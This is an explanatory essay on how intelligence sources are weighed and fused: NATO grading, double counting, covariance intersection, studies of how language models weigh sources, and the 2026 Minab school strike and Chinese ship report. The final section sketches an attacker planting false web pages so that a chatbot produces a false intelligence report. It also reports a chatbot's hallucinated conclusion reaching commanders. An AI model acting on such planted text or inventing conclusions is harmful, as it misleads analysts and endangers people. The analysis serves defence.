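Few providers had published a summary of their training data by early 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found five as of 12 January. Four passed the paper's quality assessment, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got top marks throughout. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March. The success of small open-source teams suggests that the work is manageable, though a company with many private sources has more information to collect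 and more reason to keep its sources secret.

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 recipients were companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Summaries for older models are not due until August 2027, so a missing summary is not always a breach. For these models, the European Commission also lets providers leave gaps where information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they state and justify each gap.

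## Combining intelligence sources of unequal reliability

An analyst who knows where every report came from still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Intelligence systems take in five broad kinds of material, which go wrong in different ways.

| Material | Common errors | Typical delay | Secrecy | How an opponent can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Cloud, shadow, the wrong vehicle type | Minutes to days | Varies, since companies sell similar pictures | Decoys and camouflage |
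| Intercepted signals | Mistranslation, missing context | Seconds to weeks | Usually very high | Staged conversations |
| Human reports | Hearsay, bad memory, invention | Days to months | High, to protect the informant | Double agents |
| Commercial data, such as ship tracks | Gaps, undisclosed processing | Seconds to months | Low, but under licence | False broadcasts |
| Open sources | Copied stories, old pictures passed off as new | Minutes | None | Planted pages |

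Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that military AI systems generally work better with more data, so there is reason to mix secret material with commercial and open sources. Its example of the risk is a case in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship. Mixing sources also helps expose deception, because a decoy that fools a camera seldom produces convincing radio traffic as well. But the system needs some way to treat a radar measurement differently from an anonymous post.

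### Letters for sources and numbers for claims

NATO grades intelligence with a two-part system that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. An officer gives the source a letter and the claim a number, and is supposed to judge the two separately.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
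| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An A5 report is an unlikely claim from a trusted source, and an E1 report is a confirmed claim from an unreliable one. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, as with a new informant, so they should not be treated as the lowest grades. A program that converted A to F into the numbers 6 to 1 would rank every new informant below a source known to be unreliable.

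Officers have not used the grades very consistently. In the 1960s, researchers found that officers mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source also determined their opinion of the claim. In a 1970s experiment, US Army captains saw pairs of graded reports and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also assigned a probability to each grade. In a third of cases, the probabilities were either equal or inconsistent with the captain's choice.

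More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated combinations of grades on scales from 0 to 100. They considered E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information more trustworthy. An earlier experiment suggested that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number disagreed. Under a different scoring rule, the 74 analysts were least consistent when the two agreed, so the earlier finding may have resulted from how it was scored.

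Disagreement about what a source's letter grade means can change a conclusion considerably. Suppose one analyst takes a grade to mean that the source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. The source's report that a brigade has moved is then $0.8/0.2=4$ times as likely if the brigade has moved as if it has not. If the probability of a move was 10% beforehand, the report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. An analyst who took the same grade to mean 90% accuracy would multiply the odds by 9 and arrive at 50%.

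### The US sourcing rules

US rules rely on written descriptions of sources. The main requirements are in two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for each source on which a specific judgement depends. The endnote should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, which discourages analysts from citing three summaries of one report. A *source descriptor* covers factors such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the risk of deception. The directive also strongly encourages analysts to summarise the sources as a whole, noting which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

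Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst may think a brigade has probably moved but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. Under the directive, the analyst must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The directive also defines words of likelihood as probability ranges, so "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

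A newer standard adds rules for open-source work. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guidance on such work, it covers citing social media posts, documenting the use of AI tools, and handling information that a commercial provider has aggregated and repackaged. Repackaging is a particular problem for analysts who compare sources, because two companies may be selling the same ship tracks.

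All these rules concern products that analysts write for readers. Directive 206 applies only to designated types of finished analysis, so it does not cover raw reports fed into a model.

### One origin counted several times

Suppose that two newspapers repeat the informant's claim about the brigade. A program that treats all three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

$$\frac19\times4^3=\frac{64}{9},\qquad\text{so the probability is}\quad\frac{64}{73}\approx88\% .$$

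The right figure is still 31%. In ODNI's vocabulary, the move has gone from "unlikely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

The correct multiplier for a second report depends on the first:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{second report}\mid\text{first report, claim true}]}{\Pr[\text{second report}\mid\text{first report, claim false}]} .$$

A newspaper that reprints everything it receives would print the story whether it was true or not, so the multiplier is 1. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that use the same wire report are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but worse than two independent investigations. If the second newspaper makes its own enquiries and prints 90% of true wire stories but only 45% of false ones, the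 multiplier is 2 and the probability rises to 47%. An independent source as good as the first would instead raise it to 64%.

Giving each report very little weight does not solve the problem if there are many reports. Suppose an analyst treats each one as only 1.05 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A hundred reports from the same person would then multiply the odds by $1.05^{100}\approx131$ and raise the claim's probability from 10% to 94%.

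NATO grades can suffer from the same mistake. If an officer takes a copy for independent confirmation, a C3 report becomes C1.

### Curveball

The best-documented human case comes from the US assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. An Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named "Curveball", told German intelligence officers that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. They passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, the US agencies stated in a joint assessment that Iraq had such factories.

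The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that virtually all the information about the mobile factories came from Curveball, and that he had made it up. US officers could not question him properly before the war, and the CIA could not interview him until March 2004.

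The agencies thought that other human sources supported his account. One of these had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that this source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, which still appeared in the October assessment and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003.

Satellite pictures of one site were also evidence against Curveball's story, because they showed a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

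Counting Curveball as a single source would have made the evidence look much thinner but would not have exposed his lie. His claims also got too much weight because nobody on the US side had established that he was reliable. Once analysts were willing to dismiss contrary evidence as deception, even evidence from a different kind of source could not correct their conclusions.

### When sensors may share an error

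Measurements have the same problem. Suppose two stations estimate how far north a ship is, and each estimate has an error variance of 4 square kilometres. If the errors are independent, the average of the two has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}=2 .$$

If the second station only relayed the first station's estimate, the average equals that estimate and its variance is still 4. A fusion program that assumes independence would report a variance of 2 whether or not the second estimate was independent. With ten copies of the same estimate, it would report a variance of 0.4, or a standard deviation of 0.63 kilometres when the real one is 2. Its 95% range would contain the ship only about 46% of the time.

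Such copies arise easily in a network. Station A sends an estimate to station B, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If A then combines this result with its original estimate, it counts its own measurement twice. After a few exchanges among several stations, nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced *covariance intersection* in 1997 for this situation. For two estimates $a$ and $b$ with variances $A$ and $B$, it gives a combined estimate $x$ with a stated variance $P$:

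$$\frac1P=\frac{\omega}{A}+\frac{1-\omega}{B},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{\omega\,a}{A}+\frac{(1-\omega)\,b}{B}\right).$$

Ordinary fusion would give both a weight of 1. Here the weights are $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, and the program chooses $\omega$ to minimise the stated uncertainty. For positions in two or more dimensions, $A$, $B$ and $P$ become matrices that also describe how errors in different directions are related.

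The method is safe because the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. If $e$ is the error of $x$, it follows that

$$\mathbb E[e^2]\le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{A}+\frac{1-\omega}{B}\right)=P$$

whatever the correlation. With two variances of 4, the stated variance is 4 for every choice of $\omega$, which is right for copies. If the two estimates were in fact independent, their average would have a variance of 2, so the program would claim only half the precision that ordinary fusion could have claimed.

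In one dimension, covariance intersection does no better than keeping the more precise estimate. It is more useful when the sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose one has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the sensors were known to be independent. If the sensors are in fact independent, the method overstates the uncertainty more as sensors are added. For ten equally good independent sensors, the stated standard deviation would be about 3.2 times larger than necessary.

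The guarantee holds only if the variances given to the program are not too small. A false ship position with a claimed variance of 0.01 would get all the weight in the one-dimensional case, because the program selects the estimate with the smallest claimed variance.

An analyst can be similarly cautious with reports of unknown origin by counting only the strongest, which gives 31% in the brigade example. But if the three reports are independent, the right answer is 88%, and the cautious analyst will dismiss a move that has probably happened. Tracing reports to their origins is therefore often worth the effort.

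### Tests of how models weigh sources

Language models could reduce some of these errors if they gave weak sources less weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, then told it that a particular news site gave a certain figure, and asked again.

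When the researchers compared two sites of different reliability, the models changed their answers more in response to the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a figure would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

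Part of the problem was that the models were poor at rating the reliability of sites. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with an established index. The models also did not fully apply their own ratings, which had a correlation of only 0.46 with the size of the change in their answers. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the size of this change and the established index from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low.

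In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) told models how accurate each source had been, so the models needed no outside knowledge to judge the sources. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. Being right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing, so a model that used the records would always side with the better source. The swap would then reverse all its choices, a change of 100 percentage points.

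They also varied who repeated a claim and whether the speakers had evidence of their own. The last four columns of the table below show how much the models' choices shifted, in percentage points. Each of the last three columns adds one change to the previous condition.

| Model | Identified the better source | Records swapped | One report repeated | Second speaker relays it | Second speaker has separate evidence |
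|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All five models could identify the better source when asked, but when the records were swapped, Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not change at all and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. An engineer who only asked a model which source was more reliable would miss this. The models that used the records well were not always the ones that responded most to separate evidence, so a single score would not describe them adequately.

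The prompt can make a large difference. With an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources increased the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them increased it to 64.4. Neither change had much effect on a smaller Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues used short fictional texts, which are much tidier than real intelligence files.

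### Tests of repeated claims

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a stronger effect of repetition in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models conflicting tables of facts about invented people and places. Most models favoured information from government agencies and newspapers over information from individuals and social media users. But when a table from one social media user appeared twice beside a single table from a government agency, all the models favoured the repeated table.

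When one table was instead attributed to two social media users, the models mostly still preferred the government. Repeated text had therefore influenced them more than the number of sources, although two users, unlike repeated text, could be independent witnesses. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Further training of one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

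Exact copies may be less of a problem for other models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested strongly discounted exact repetitions, and Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model in the table above with a large positive effect. Repetition apparently made GPT-6 Sol favour the claim less. Schuster and colleagues tested older models and did not let them reason before choosing, which may explain some of the difference.

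Models have more difficulty when the wording varies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct documents. It also finds that models give too much weight to several papers about one clinical trial. Medical reviewers count trials rather than papers, and can use registration records to link papers from the same trial. Intelligence analysts seldom have equivalent records, because agencies keep informants' identities secret.

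Some models accept unsupported claims so readily that repetition hardly matters. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged 80 lies about invented people, and Gemini Flash accepted 93% of them after a single report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) observes that warning a model about shared sources can make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

Asking several models for a second opinion adds less than their number suggests. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test in which nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$, a common formula for the effective number of votes among $n$ models is

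$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

Nine models count as two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that value, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.3.

### How grades disappear before a model reads the report

Even a model that weighs sources well needs to receive their grades. Suppose an analyst writes that an informant of unknown reliability claims the 12th Missile Brigade has moved, and puts the grade, F3, in an endnote. A retrieval program cuts the report into short passages, so the model may receive the sentence with its endnote number but not the endnote. Another program shortens the sentence to "the 12th Missile Brigade has moved". A third copies this into a database that has columns for the unit and its location but none for the grade.

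The next analyst finds the move in an official database and cites the database as a second source. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, models favoured information from government agencies over information from individuals. The informant's claim may therefore gain weight once its original source is no longer attached.

An attacker can also add a false source. "Evidence Integration in Large Language Models" found that a message's claimed origin changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the text authenticated that origin. A model cannot verify a line of text that names a ministry, but a program outside the model can check a digital signature.

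Engineers can store the grade, date and origin of a report with every passage taken from it, then group the passages by origin before a model answers from them. Ten versions of one informant's story would then count as one vote in a defence like RobustRAG. Some software does not yet use this information. *ConflictScore* (2026), which describes a tool for measuring how models handle contradictory documents, acknowledges that the tool treats all documents equally.

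### Secrecy as an obstacle to checking

Grouping by origin requires information that agencies often remove on purpose. A *tearline* is a version of a report with sensitive details removed so that more people can read it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells agencies to produce tearlines at the lowest classification level that still protects their sources and methods. Directive 206 lets agencies change or remove the sourcing in less secret copies if necessary, and requires them to remove it before public release. A system with many users may therefore receive a claim without the sourcing details that would give reason to doubt it.

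The directive allows a less secret copy of a report to keep the report's unclassified identifier, so a program can recognise two versions of the same report. But the identifier does not show whether two different reports came from the same informant. If one agency calls an informant "a former engineer" and another calls him "a source with direct access", only someone with access to both files can discover that they mean the same man.

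In a crisis, agencies may send out a report without full sourcing if they reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. A document store could then contain both versions, and a program that did not link them would count the report twice.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. An analyst with a satellite picture that contradicts an informant's claim may not have clearance to see who made it, and the officers who know the informant may never see the picture. If the informant turns out to have lied, the agency has to find and withdraw every copy, tearline, summary and database entry containing the claim, including those in systems where it cannot reveal why.

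## Two data failures in the 2026 Iran war, and the threat of deliberate corruption

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at a site in southern Iran that was listed as a military base. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for US targeting. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the site, which was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

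That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. No published account of either case mentions an attacker.

Most of the public information about Minab comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Reuters, CNN and Bloomberg. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* appeared on 11 March. CNN published its main account on 7 July, and Aydogan (2026) summarises it for the Turkish agency Anadolu. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many other outlets repeated these stories without adding confirmation. Some officials may have spoken to more than one of Reuters, CNN and Bloomberg, so agreement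 between the three accounts could be weaker evidence than it looks.

### How a school stayed on file as a base

The last column of this table gives a check that could have caught the error at each step.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Account | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classification | The site stayed on file as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Bloomberg | A date by which someone must review each record |
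| Visible changes | A fence and a separate entrance had appeared by 2016, and the building work seems to have been complete by 2017 | CNN, Bloomberg | Comparison with a recent image |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | An analyst logged the changes in an unconnected system | Bloomberg | A search of all systems for notes about the same place |
| Target file | Officials appear to have used out-of-date intelligence | Reuters | A fresh look at what the site is used for |
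| Warnings | Databases marked the information as old, and commanders approved targets anyway | CNN | A rule that nobody can waive the warning without a current image |
| Entry into Maven | The site went into the targeting software with its old classification | Bloomberg | The record's age and warnings, shown beside the target |
| Approval | No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Bloomberg | A review by people who work from other evidence |

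Accounts give slightly different dates for the changes, but the dates are compatible, since a satellite image shows only that a wall existed by the day it was taken. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried Washington Post reporting, says a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. Just Security, a website on law and national security, adds that the site lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances. Bloomberg describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. By the time of the strike, the record had been wrong for about ten years.

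The classification was probably accurate when someone first entered it, but it drifted out of date when the site changed and the record wasn't updated. In the reported accounts, nobody had tampered with the record, and it did come from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data that officers used for the coordinates, according to The New York Times (2026). A hash or signature would therefore have verified the record without revealing that it was out of date.

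CNN's sources said a finding was recorded in a separate tool but never reached the main database, which fits Bloomberg's account of the 2019 note. A program could search every system for notes about places within, say, 200 metres of a proposed target. It would have to match coordinates instead of names, because one system might list the site as a school and another as a naval facility. It would also need access to every system, which agencies often restrict to protect their sources.

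### The warnings about old data

CNN's most serious claim is that the military's own software had flagged the problem. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* names the two databases as MIDB, an older system, and MARS, its planned replacement. The Chinese agency Xinhua, also relaying CNN's report, says both indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to Al Jazeera, a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

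Thousands of Iranian target records were awaiting updates when the war began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's summary of CNN's report. That many warnings would have been hard to act on quickly. If 3,000 records had needed review at two hours each, sixty analysts working ten hours a day would have needed ten days. The warnings also showed only that a record was old, so a base unchanged since 2013 would get the same warning as one that now contained a school.

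Analysts therefore had to choose an order, and they updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That makes sense for locations, because a launcher's recorded position may be wrong within an hour, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and this becomes more likely the longer the site waits for review. Analysts could have ranked the fixed sites separately, starting with those where an error would endanger the most people.

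A quick look at recent images might have been enough to show that the site was civilian. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the school's yard. KTNV, a US television station, reported that the Associated Press had found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian. The strike came on a Saturday morning, when the Iranian school week begins.

### The death toll

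The published figures vary, partly because they count different groups.

| Origin of the figure | Where it appears | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Reuters, March | 150 students | 150 students |
| Iranian authorities | The New York Times, as Human Rights Watch cites it | At least 175 | Not given |
| Iranian state media | CNN, July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | Antiwar.com | 156 | 120 students |
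| Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | NPR, October | At least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but this was not a full count. The most detailed count is the prosecutor's, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

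Amnesty reports the same total and the same number of children. So does Drop Site, an investigative outlet that interviewed witnesses, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). All three may have used one list of names, in which case they should count as one source. The prosecutor's figure is lower than the state media's, though both come from Iranian officials.

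### Weighing the causes

Without the outdated classification, the school building would presumably not have been on the target list. The neighbouring base might still have been on it, but planners would have known there was a school next door. But outdated records are common in large databases, so this error alone does not explain why nobody caught it in time.

After the record itself, the strongest reported cause of the strike is the decision to go ahead despite the warnings. Two of CNN's sources said this decision contributed directly. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon's leaders were pressing Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, to supply targets quickly.

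A fixed site can usually wait a few days for a review, which is a good argument against the haste. But commanders had a military reason to strike the Revolutionary Guard's naval bases on the first day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The need for speed still does not explain why nobody checked each base against a recent picture.

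The effect of staff cuts is less certain. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. If a basic check takes 15 minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in two and a half ten-hour days, while one person would need 25 days. But officials told Bloomberg that Centcom had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so a full team might not have seen the list either. The team's reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this site.

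Other staff also took part in the process. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets. But if they all rely on the same old record, they will tend to miss the same error, so adding reviewers helps only if at least some of them use other evidence.

### Maven's part

The Maven Smart System is software from the US company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. Commanders use it to plan and run operations, including selecting targets. Staff used to take hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

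The Minab site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. None of the reports describes an AI model misclassifying an image of the school as a base. The site had been misclassified before the software was used in the war, and the new, faster process left people less time to question the classification. It is unclear how much of the recommendation came from Maven and how much from the people using it.

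Having 150 inputs doesn't protect against this kind of error. If only one of them contains a site's official classification, the other 149 can improve the map, the weather forecast and the list of available aircraft without correcting that classification. Another input might show children in a yard, but a person or a program would have to compare that picture with the classification to catch the error.

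Officials in the inquiry said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. The claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's report, because staff who had already seen warnings in the databases would not have needed Maven to provide them. Commanders may have waived the warnings early on, and people who later saw the target in Maven may then have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked it. The published evidence does not show whether this happened.

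A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates that its software failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. Palantir may therefore have met its obligations while some of the staff relied on a check that did not exist.

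One person familiar with the matter said that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to rule it out, and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that it would have caught the Minab error. The check could have used the 2019 note only if Maven had access to the system that held it.

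No one has published the share of bad targets that the new check catches or its false positive rate. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound targets, a list of 1,000 sound targets will produce about 50 false alarms, and commanders in a hurry could ignore those too.

### What investigators have published

By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had published no findings from its inquiry into the school strike. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official, however, said the investigation was still under way. A House Armed Services Committee bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft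 has a similar purpose.

The inquiry may also have gaps. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike for months. CNN described a first review as "more surface-level". A full review could establish when someone last checked the record, who waived the warnings and what the staff using Maven saw on their screens.

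According to Bloomberg, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that US forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and judged this to be worse than negligence. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. If CNN's account of the warnings is correct, commanders had a specific reason to check, which supports the mission's finding.

### The report on the Chinese ship

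The second case rests on CNN's reporting alone. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and the other published versions cite them. Four sources told them that the US military had prepared to intercept the ship. Fewer sources supported the more dramatic details. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary.

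The sequence began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret intercepted signals from government databases and concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

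Shortly before the planned boarding, officials read the report more closely and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

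These accounts show that a false inference reached commanders as ordinary reporting, but they do not show that any of the chatbot's source material was corrupted. The chatbot may have invented a link between the manifest and nuclear weapons, connected the ship with an intercepted message about another ship, misread the name of an ordinary industrial part, or repeated a false statement from a web page. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for false output that a model makes up, but the published details are too few to rule out the other explanations.

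Ships also carry parts for nuclear weapons so rarely that most such alarms would probably be false even from a chatbot that seldom makes mistakes, just as most documents that a filter flags as poisoned are clean. Such an alarm may justify an analyst's attention, but it is a poor basis on its own for boarding a ship.

### Why the ship report looked sound

Many people would be cautious about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but once it was formatted as a standard report, readers had little reason to suspect how the analyst had arrived at it. The second use of AI could make the claim more convincing without changing any facts. The manifest and the intercepted signals may have been real and correctly sourced, but the chatbot supplied the conclusion that connected them.

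Different checks would have applied at each stage:

- When the chatbot answered, the analyst could have asked for the line of the manifest and the intercepted passage behind each claim, then opened the originals. A chatbot can misquote, so its own summary of the evidence would not have been enough.
- Before writing the report, a second analyst could have read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's conclusion. An analyst who already knows the conclusion is more likely to read an ambiguous item as a weapon part.
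- The report template could have had a compulsory field for the use of AI, and a separate place for inferences that no source had stated. Careful source grades would not have been enough, because a grade for the manifest does not apply to a conclusion drawn from it.
- Before the aircraft took off, commanders could have asked Special Operations Command Pacific whether its information supported the claim.

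The close reading just before the operation is the only check known to have worked in either case. The sources do not explain what prompted it. Perhaps officials looked again because boarding a Chinese ship was unusual and obviously dangerous. The Minab site was one of more than 1,000 targets on a single day, so no individual target would have received as much attention.

US officials told CNN there is no single standard for verifying information from AI tools, because different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. One source said the error was not isolated in the intelligence community. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources also said that AI puts analysts under pressure to work faster and that younger analysts tend to trust it too readily.

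Supporters of rapid adoption reply that faster analysis could decide a war against an opponent such as China. Hindustan Times reports that Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models at all classification levels. Nobody has published how many accurate reports analysts have written with chatbots, or how often they make comparable mistakes without them. Analysts believed Curveball's fabrications without using AI. The ship case shows that a serious error can get through the system, but not how often this happens.

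### What an attacker could do

Two studies from 2026 consider deliberate interference with military AI. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could affect escalation, trust and attribution (identifying the attacker). It argues that researchers have concentrated on the effects of AI systems that work well and have seldom studied the strategic effects of disrupting them.

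The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* came from a project with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist that included expert interviews, a private workshop and scenario development. The report lists several ways to attack military AI, including poisoning training data, stealing model weights, blinding or spoofing sensors, and damaging data centres and communications. It concludes that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of weakness but leaves more room for human error. It also judges people to be more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computers.

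The Minab and ship cases partly fit that judgement, because commanders reportedly approved the Minab target despite warnings about old data, and an analyst sent out the ship report without noticing the chatbot's mistake. But the Atlantic Council's concerns about people also include phishing and the loss of skills, and neither case provides evidence for those. Its conclusions are informed expert opinions, not measurements of how often each kind of attack succeeds.

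The evidence for the different threats is of very unequal strength:

| Event or threat | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An old target record contributes to a strike | Anonymous officials in several outlets | Reported event, no attacker known |
| A chatbot's false inference starts a military operation | CNN's anonymous sources | Reported event, no attacker known |
| Jamming disrupts GPS in combat | The war in Ukraine, as the Atlantic Council describes it | Documented interference |
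| False tracks put warships near Sevastopol | Webcams that showed the ships in Odesa | Documented false data |
| Planted text changes a model's answer | Experiments such as PoisonedRAG | Demonstrated outside military use |
| Poisoned training data corrupts a military model | The Atlantic Council's list of attack methods | Expert judgement |
| Opponents answer military AI with nuclear weapons | An Atlantic Council scenario | Hypothetical, and judged less likely |

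An attacker could try to reproduce the ship error on purpose. A third country that wanted a clash between the United States and China, for example, could publish pages claiming that a little-known shipping company supplies parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It would then wait for an analyst to ask a chatbot about one of the company's ships. Few genuine pages would exist to contradict the false ones. The attacker would still need the chatbot to search the open web and find the pages. The false claim could then follow the same route as the real error, from the chatbot's answer to a standard report and on to commanders.

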